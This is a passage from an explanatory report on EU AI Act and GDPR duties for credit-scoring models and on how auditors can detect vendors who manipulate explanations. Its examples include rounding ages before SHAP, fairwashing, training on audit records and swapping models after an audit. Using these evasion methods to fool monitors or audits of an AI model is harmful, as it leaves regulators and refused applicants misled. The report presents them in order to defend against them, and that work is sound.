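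The vendor could be fined for supplying misleading information if it gave the authority the altered explanation in reply to a request. The maximum fine is generally €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for violating Ann's right to an explanation under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of turnover.

Bodies that enforce equality law can now obtain records through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer where necessary. This could matter for age discrimination, because an equality body has more reason than a financial supervisor to ask how a lender uses age.

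### When do these duties apply?

The Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in areas such as credit, employment and education from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. The EU explains in the recitals that technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late, which made compliance harder than expected.

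| Duty | Who receives the information | Start date for a credit-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation, GDPR Article 15 | Applicant | Already applies |
| Access to information, GDPR Article 58 | Data protection authority | Already applies |
| Explanation, AI Act Article 86 | Applicant | August 2, 2026 on paper; probably December 2, 2027 or later in practice |
| Transparency, Article 13 | Lender | December 2, 2027 |
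| Data governance, Article 10 | No direct recipient | December 2, 2027 |
| Technical documentation, Article 11 and Annex IV | Authorities | December 2, 2027 |
| Access to data and code, Article 74 | Market surveillance authority | August 2, 2026 on paper; few duties to enforce before December 2, 2027 |

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86 with the other high-risk rules, because it delayed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Wendehorst and Dorffner, writing before the amendment, agreed with commentators who thought Article 86 belonged beside Article 26, which lists deployers' other duties. If legislators had put it there, the delay would have covered it.

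But Ann probably can't use Article 86 yet. It applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, is among the postponed rules. Her lawyers could argue that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, the list that includes credit scoring, so it doesn't need Article 6. Even then, the AI Act exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly after that date. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, confirms that the cut-off for existing systems moved along with the new deadlines. On that reading, the exemption covers every credit model now in use.

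The exemption could give vendors a reason to hide a problem instead of fixing it. Retraining the model in 2028 to stop it relying on age might count as a significant change and bring the system under the Act. Rounding the ages in an audit file would leave the system's design unchanged, so the exemption would probably still apply. The GDPR has no such exemption, so Ann's lender would still owe her a true explanation of an automated refusal.

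Enforcement also depends on each country appointing the necessary authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that several countries had still not done so a year after the deadline. The European Commission and the European Data Protection Board are writing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported in June that the final version could be ready by the end of the year.

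### Can the refused applicant rely on the lender's explanation at all?

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations of this kind cannot serve their legal purpose. A developer debugging a model wants informative explanations. A lender that has refused an applicant has an incentive to give her an explanation she can't contest, because it expects that she may use it to challenge the refusal.

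The legal purpose of explanations is to create trust and to help people contest decisions or do better next time, and false explanations do neither. But Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's decision usually has no single true reason against which to check an explanation. The lender can choose the explainer, its settings, the model and the reference data, and can defend many different combinations.

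In their experiments, these choices could change the explanation considerably. For one person in a census dataset, SHAP gave age a large attribution, while DiCE, a method based on small changes that would reverse the decision, gave the most importance to capital gains. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP's explanations of the same prediction could differ substantially between the two models. In an artificial example, comparing a person with their own group instead of the whole population moved almost all the importance from one feature to another.

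The binning attack fits this account of the lender's incentives, but it is harder to defend than a choice between explainers. All the methods in these experiments used the person's real data. In the attack, the lender explains the decision as if Ann were 40 when she is 30, and an authority can establish her age without deciding which explainer is best.

A ban on false inputs would still leave the lender other options. The table uses the refusal-notice example, in which each year of age adds 0.01 to the score. The last row compares Ann with younger applicants whose average age is 32 and who otherwise resemble the full set of applicants.

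| Explanation | Age used for Ann | Average age in the background | Attribution of age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with all applicants | 30 | 42 | −0.12 | 0.39 |
| The binning attack | 40 | 42 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| Compared with younger applicants | 30 | 32 | −0.02 | 0.39 |

The last explanation makes age look as unimportant as the attack does, but it uses Ann's real age and adds up to her real score. The lender could say it was comparing her with her peers. US rules describe two acceptable comparison groups for choosing the reasons in a refusal notice, but neither Article 86 nor the Court's ruling specifies one. A European court might still decide that this explanation concealed a main element of the decision, but it would have no rule about comparison groups to rely on, so the argument of Bordt and colleagues is strongest in this case.

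A lender has less room to mislead when a question has only one answer. The Court suggested that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result. In this example, Ann would have received the loan if she had been 42 and otherwise the same, whichever explainer or background the lender used. But the lender chooses which changes to mention. On a German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different sets of changes that would have reversed the decision for each person. The lender could tell Ann about her debts and leave out her age. If Ann or an authority could choose the question, the lender would find it much harder to mislead her.

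### Can documents and access make up for weak explanations?

An authority doesn't have to rely on the lender's explanation. Bordt and colleagues point out that checking whether an explanation fits a model requires being able to query the model, and anyone who can do that can test the model directly. An examiner could enter Ann's record with an age of 30 and then 42, and see the decision change from refusal to approval. The AI Act's documentation and access duties provide what such an examiner needs, including the original training data and a description of the inputs.

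Bordt and colleagues doubt that this fully solves the problem. They worry that documentation may only make a system look objective, and that an examiner would need a lot of staff and money to investigate a system built by a large team. Even with all the code and data, an examiner may be unable to show that a developer chose one reasonable model over another for a bad reason. This objection is serious when a vendor trains hundreds of models and keeps the one with the most convenient explanation.

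The objection is weaker for the binning attack, because an examiner can find it just by comparing one column of the audit file with the original records. An examiner who knew to look could probably do this in an afternoon. Getting an examiner to look is harder, because the altered explanation gives Ann no reason to complain. Authorities would therefore need to inspect some lenders without waiting for complaints.

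Bordt and colleagues wrote about a draft of the AI Act that gave the people affected no right to an explanation. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed such a right, which became Article 86, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. These changes make it easier to punish a company for a misleading explanation, although the company being challenged still writes the explanation itself.

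Bordt and colleagues also discuss requiring models simple enough to understand without a separate explainer. With a scorecard, for example, a lender could show Ann how many points she lost for her age. The expert's list in the Vienna case would suit such a model well, because the age bands and their points are the model itself. Bordt and colleagues expect simple models to be harder to misrepresent, but knew of no research testing this when the two sides have opposing interests.

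## How can an auditor detect or prevent the manipulation?

An auditor can expose the manipulation by checking whether the explainer received the same age as the live model. Hwang and colleagues leave technical defences to others and advise only that audits cover data engineering, the work of turning raw records into a model's inputs. Other researchers have built or proposed tools that could help, but no published study appears to have tested any of them against the binning attack, so their usefulness has to be inferred from how the attack works.

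The attack exploits the auditor's assumptions that the ages in the file are real, that the vendor's age bands are as good as any others, that attributions are the right evidence, and that the audited system is the one that refused Ann. Each defence replaces one of these assumptions with a check, but a vendor can usually get around the check by exploiting another assumption.

### Start from the application form

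An auditor can start from the original application instead of the table that the vendor prepared. KernelSHAP works with any function that returns a score, so the auditor can treat the lender's data preparation and model as one function and explain how Ann's application produces her score. Her age goes in as 30, and if the live system uses exact ages, no later step changes it to 40.

For this, the auditor needs raw records, for the background data as well as for Ann, and a working copy of every processing step the lender applies to them. The computing time is modest. Patel needed about 2.5 seconds for each KernelSHAP explanation, so at that speed 300 applicants would take about 12 minutes, and all 46,144 people in ACS Income would take about 32 hours.

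The auditor still has to trust that the copy matches the live system. Patel's identity implies that if the vendor's copy contained a rounding step that the live system lacks, SHAP would give the same misleading numbers as it does for rounded rows. A hash of the model's parameters wouldn't reveal the extra step, because the rounding happens before the model and doesn't change its parameters. A hash of the whole pipeline would reveal it, but only if the auditor had a trustworthy hash of the live pipeline to compare it with.

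A simpler check is to compare the audit file with production records. A lender's logs should show the row that the live model received for each applicant and the score it returned. In the straight-line example, the log for the 22-year-old would show an age of 22 and a score of 0.25, while the audit file would show 34 and 0.37. Rounding changes all six ages in that example, so comparing any one record would expose it. Comparing only the decisions would miss most of the changes, because most altered rows still lead to the original decision. If the vendor had altered only 1% of the records, the auditor would need to compare about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one. An auditor investigating a complaint should start with the complainant's record.

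The comparison has to match records person by person. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines whether statistical tests on the distribution of values can detect audit samples that a company has manipulated to look fair. Such tests may suit an auditor who cannot link individual records, but some would miss the rounding of the six ages. Rounding leaves the mean at 42, so a test that compares means would find no difference. A test that compares variances might detect the change, since the variance falls from 186.7 to 128. Neither test would help if the vendor had swapped ages between applicants, because the column would still contain the same values.

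The vendor also controls its own logs. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that, in its formal model of an audit, an auditor with no external reference cannot detect fairwashing. It also shows how the chance of detection depends on the quality of a trusted second source, which can be imperfect. Age is easier to check, because Ann knows hers and official documents record it. Race is harder, because the only record may be the category an applicant ticked on the lender's own form.

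### Try the other reasonable choices

Sometimes an auditor can get only age bands, perhaps because the vendor has raised privacy concerns. The auditor can still find out how much the explanation depends on the value that represents each band.

The vendor describes the 22-year-old in the earlier example as "under 50" and records the age as 34. The model adds 0.01 to the score per year of age, and the mean age in the background is still 42. If the lender accepts applicants from the age of 18, an auditor who enters every age from 18 to 49 will find that the attribution of age runs from −0.24 to +0.07. The vendor's figure of −0.08 is within that range, but the auditor can't tell from the supplied data which value is right. Reporting the whole range would show readers that, given only the age band, age could have hurt this applicant a lot or even helped slightly.

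When exact ages are available, the auditor can compare several sets of bins and report the results beside the explainer's own noise, which is how much its output changes when it is rerun. In Patel's measurements, binning changed age's share of the total SHAP attribution for the median person by 0.3 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the bins, while rerunning SHAP with another seed changed it by about 0.1. For LIME, binning changed the share by 0.02 to 1.2 points, and a rerun changed it by 0.4. Patel recommends that anyone who blames an unstable explanation on a data-preparation choice also report the noise, which takes only a few more runs to measure. Patel's full set of SHAP runs, with nine conditions and three seeds, took a little over a minute per person.

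The auditor has to choose the representations used to calculate the range, and include exact age among them. If the vendor chooses them, it can leave out those that reveal the model's reliance on age. The range would also look reassuringly narrow if the file contained only the ages 34 and 58, because regrouping them can never produce more than two groups.

The auditor should treat all the one-hot columns of a categorical feature as a single feature, as Patel did, because adding up their separate attributions can give the wrong total. Grouping the columns also reduces the number of coalitions, from about $8 \times 10^{31}$ for Patel's 106 encoded columns to 4,096 for the 12 features.

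Patel also removed a column that repeated people's education as a number, because it would have split one piece of information across two features. A vendor building a new model could use such duplication to make age look less important. If half of the effect of age came through "age" and half through "years since 18th birthday", the 22-year-old's attribution of −0.20 would become two attributions of −0.10, and credit history, at −0.15, would rank above both. To group the two columns, the auditor would have to notice that they belong together. Grouping would not restore race categories that the vendor had merged before the audit.

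### Change the age and watch the score

The auditor can also check whether age affects the 22-year-old's score without using attributions, by entering the same application twice, once with an age of 22 and once with 42. The live model returns 0.25 and 0.45, a rise of 0.20. This result doesn't depend on SHAP, the background data or the vendor's age bands. The auditor doesn't need the applicant's real age either. If the row arrives with the age recorded as 34, replacing it with 22 and then 42 gives the same two scores.

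This works on the frozen model in the binning attack because the model still responds to exact ages. It fails if the vendor has placed a rounding step between the auditor and the model.

| Age entered | Live model | Audit copy that rounds ages first |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 42 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 54 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Change from 22 to 42 | +0.20 | 0 |

An auditor who tried every age would see that the copy's score is flat up to 49 and then jumps. A lender that really uses age bands would produce the same pattern, so the auditor would have to compare the copy's scores with live ones. The live score of 0.25 for the 22-year-old would be enough to distinguish manipulation from real use of age bands.

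Direct tests take little compute. Trying every age from 17 to 94 for one person means running the model on 78 rows, while KernelSHAP with Patel's settings ran it on 60,000 rows to explain one prediction (1,500 coalitions, each with 40 background people).

An auditor can learn little about other applicants from a single test if the features interact. In the made-up scores for Ann's lender, raising the age from 30 to 40 adds 0.35 for an applicant with a bachelor's degree, 0.29 for one who finished only high school and 0.20 for one with a master's. The auditor should therefore test many applicants and several ages. Some of the altered applications will be implausible, such as one from a 42-year-old whose first job began last year. A vendor could exploit this by making the system respond differently to unusual rows, as Slack and colleagues did with the artificial rows that explainers generate.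 A test would be harder to recognise if it described a believable person and arrived through the ordinary application process.

Changing only the age also fails to detect proxies for age. If the model ignored age but penalised short credit histories, the two scores would be identical, although young applicants would still do worse on average.

### Compare what happens to real groups

Comparing approval rates by age or race can reveal a gap between groups. The auditor needs the real decisions and each person's protected characteristics, but doesn't need an explainer or access to the model. Rounding the ages in an audit file doesn't change the decisions, so the vendor can't hide a gap that way if the auditor groups people by their real ages. However, the comparison doesn't show why a gap exists.

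A vendor can also behave well for the people in the audit and badly towards everyone else. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room this leaves. In their model, the auditor records the decisions for at most $B$ people. The company may then deploy any other model that makes the same decisions for those people. The resulting increase in the gap between the groups' approval rates can always reach at least

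$$\max\left\{\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}},\ 0\right\}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap (refused members of the favoured group and approved members of the other), and $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group.

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 older applicants and 500 of 1,000 younger ones. The gap is 0.10, and $N$ is 400 refused older applicants plus 500 approved younger ones, or 900. If the auditor checks 300 people, the lender can afterwards increase the gap by 0.60, to 0.70, however well the auditor chose the 300. To rule out any increase, the auditor would have to check all 900.

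This is a worst case, because a real company can't always find a usable model that reverses exactly the decisions it wants. Verma and colleagues tested logistic regression and neural networks on three public datasets and found less room for manipulation than the formula allows. Larger audits reduced the room for manipulation but didn't eliminate it. Requiring the audit sample to reflect the model's overall gap can allow more manipulation in the worst case, because it restricts which people the auditor may check.

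Direct tests have the same weakness, because a vendor could pass one with a model that ignores age and then deploy a different one. The auditor can test the live system repeatedly, or require the vendor to commit to one system in a way that others can verify.

### Fix the choices and record the steps

An auditor who sees a low rank for age usually can't tell how many groupings the vendor tried before finding it. Fixing the bins, the background data and the explainer's settings in advance, as Patel did, would address this with little effort, but the vendor has the data from the start and could still search privately before registering the grouping it prefers. X-hacking would remain possible for the same reason. The auditor gets more protection by making these choices personally, after the vendor has handed over the model.

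Provenance tools record where data came from and what has happened to them since. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) reviews such tools and finds that most are for images. Under one standard, C2PA, a camera signs each photo, and editing software adds a signed record of later changes. A lender could do something similar for applications, with a signed entry for the step that turned 30 into 40. But a signature shows only who made a record and that nobody has changed it since, so a vendor that controls the software that prepares the data can sign a false history.

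A zero-knowledge proof gives a stronger guarantee. It lets one party convince another that a computation was correct without revealing secret inputs, such as a model's parameters. It usually builds on a cryptographic commitment, which hides data from others and prevents the sender from changing them later.

Balan and colleagues found few proofs that cover the step from raw to prepared data. One system handles two standard mathematical transformations. Another handles basic table operations such as filtering, sorting and aggregation, but not model-specific preparation. In March 2025 they knew of no complete system that linked raw data, training and predictions. They suggest that proofs of training and prediction could start from the raw data and include the preparation. Rounding an age is simple, so proving it would probably add little computation. The proof would also need a trustworthy starting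 point, such as a signed application from Ann that gives her real age. Otherwise the vendor could round the age before the proof began.

### What does ExpProof prove?

The closest existing tool is a system for proving that an explanation is correct. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, designed it for a bank that wants to keep its model secret and a customer who doesn't trust the bank's explanations. It uses LIME and works as follows:

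1. The bank publishes a commitment to the model's parameters and another to a secret random number. The model's general structure is public, and the explainer's settings are either public or committed in advance.
2. The customer submits a row of data, $x$, and a second random number.
3. The bank runs the model on $x$ and generates variations on the row. The two random numbers together determine the variations, so the bank can't pick convenient ones.
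4. The bank runs the model on every variation, fits LIME's linear formula to the results and lists the features with the largest coefficients.
5. The bank produces a proof that it used the committed model throughout, generated the variations correctly, fitted the formula closely enough and listed the right features. The customer's computer checks the proof.

Repeating the linear fit inside a proof would be slow, so the bank instead supplies an upper bound on how good any fit could be. The proof then shows that the actual fit comes close to that bound.

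If the check succeeds, the bank can't have used one model for the decision on $x$ and another for its explanation, given different customers different models, or adjusted LIME's settings after seeing the result. The customer gets these guarantees without seeing the model's parameters.

Yadav and colleagues measured the overhead on three public datasets, including Adult, using 300 variations per LIME explanation. The figures below are for the version of LIME they recommend, which weights all variations equally.

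| | Small neural network | Random forest of 5 or 6 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a proof | 1.17 minutes | 2.02 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.14 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 16.2 KB |

A proof that takes 1.17 minutes is practical for one refused applicant, but proofs for all 46,144 people in ACS Income would take more than five weeks on one such server if it produced them one at a time. The models were also small. Patel's forest had 200 trees, and Patel's LIME runs used 5,000 variations. The researchers had to round the neural networks' parameters so that the networks would work with the proof software. This rounding lowered test accuracy by about one percentage point.

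ExpProof doesn't cover preprocessing. The proof starts with the row $x$, so it doesn't verify how Ann's application became that row. If $x$ contains an age of 40, the bank can produce a valid proof that it explained the committed model's decision about a 40-year-old. In the refusal-notice example, Ann's score is 0.39 at 30 and 0.49 at 40. Both scores lead to a refusal, so the decision in the proof would match the one she received.

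Unlike an applicant who receives only a list of reasons, Ann could look for her age in $x$, which is not secret. But the features in these experiments were standardised, so each number shows how far a value lies from the average. With the six ages from the straight-line example, 30 would appear as −0.88 and 40 as −0.15. She would need the conversion rule to see that anything was wrong.

The attack also depends on when the bank runs ExpProof. If the same run produces both the live decision and the explanation, a rounded age affects both, and the explanation is true of the decision. The attack is possible only if the bank first decides using exact ages and later runs ExpProof on a different row. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence that the proof belongs to the original decision.

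Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a vendor could train a biased model to produce harmless-looking explanations, which ExpProof would correctly verify. Preventing this would require a proof about the training as well.

### Proofs about training and audit tests

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, a method for auditing neural networks. The company commits to its training data and parameters and proves that training on those data produced those parameters. An auditor can then request almost any calculation on the committed data and model, and the company returns the answer with a proof that it is correct.

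ZKAudit could make the binning attack harder. The attack needs exact ages for training and rounded ages for the explanation, but ZKAudit can run an audit on the same committed data used to train the model. An auditor could request SHAP values for people in the training data, or the average change in score if everyone were 20 years older. This protection would disappear if the auditor examined new applicants whose records the vendor prepared separately.

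Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state two main limits of ZKAudit. It doesn't protect against a company that manipulates the data before committing to them, and it reveals the model's architecture. They add that a complete audit would need other methods to show that the input data are valid and that the company prepared them correctly. So ZKAudit, like ExpProof, doesn't check the step at which the vendor rounds Ann's age.

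The cost of an audit depends on what it checks. Checking whether a film recommender had ranked an item unfairly low cost between $0.42 and $10.59. A test for demographic disparities, run on a dataset of flower pictures to measure the computation, cost $108. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, involved training the film recommender twice to see how a change would affect its recommendations. Testing the effect of changing an applicant's age doesn't require retraining, so it should cost far less.

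Even a correct proof can give false assurance if the vendor knows the audit data in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine published schemes for certifying secret models and found three vulnerable, and three more vulnerable if the audit uses public data. In the attack, the vendor designs its training data around the audit records, so that an honestly trained model does well on those records and badly elsewhere. One model could pass an audit that required 99% accuracy and then be right less than 30% of the time on new data. In another test, the gap between the sexes in the rate of favourable predictions was close to 0 in the audit and close to 1 outside it. The training data could still pass standard statistical comparisons with the audit data.

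The nine schemes did not include ExpProof or ZKAudit, but the remedy is relevant to both. Luck and colleagues prove that an audit is secure if the company first commits to its model, the auditor then draws fresh data, and the company proves the result on those data. With 10,000 fresh records, an accuracy audit would have at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing a model whose error rate exceeded the limit by more than four percentage points. Their proof applies to any property that an auditor can estimate reliably from a random sample. They work out the details for accuracy and equal approval rates, but not for the importance of a feature.

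Fresh data would help against the binning attack only if the vendor didn't prepare them. The auditor would have to draw raw applications, and the vendor's commitment would have to cover its data-preparation code as well as the model. A European data protection authority could demand the applications and the code, but a private consultant would need the vendor's agreement.

The table separates the tools and results that researchers have tested or proved for other purposes from measures that remain proposals as defences.

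| Measure | Access the auditor needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the whole pipeline | Raw records and the deployed pipeline | Proposal |
| Compare explained and production records | Both sets of records, and ideally the application forms | Proposal; a proof supports the need for a second source |
| Report a range of representations | Exact values, or bands and permission to query the model | Proposal; Patel measured such ranges |
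| Treat one-hot columns as one feature | The pipeline, or a list of which columns belong together | Mathematical proof and tests on honest explanations |
| Change only the applicant's age | Queries to the deployed model | Proposal |
| Compare outcomes by group | Real decisions and protected characteristics | Tested against a vendor that changes models after the audit |
| Fix the analysis in advance | A dated plan that the vendor can't alter | Proposal; Patel used one for research |
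| Record or prove data preparation | Trusted raw data and a verifiable record of each step | Working tools, mostly for images |
| ExpProof | The input row, the commitments and the proof | Working system with measured costs |
| ZKAudit | The commitments, the proofs and the model's architecture | Working system with measured costs |
| Commit first, then test fresh data | The commitment, the proof and raw records that the vendor hasn't prepared | General security proof, worked out for accuracy and group fairness |
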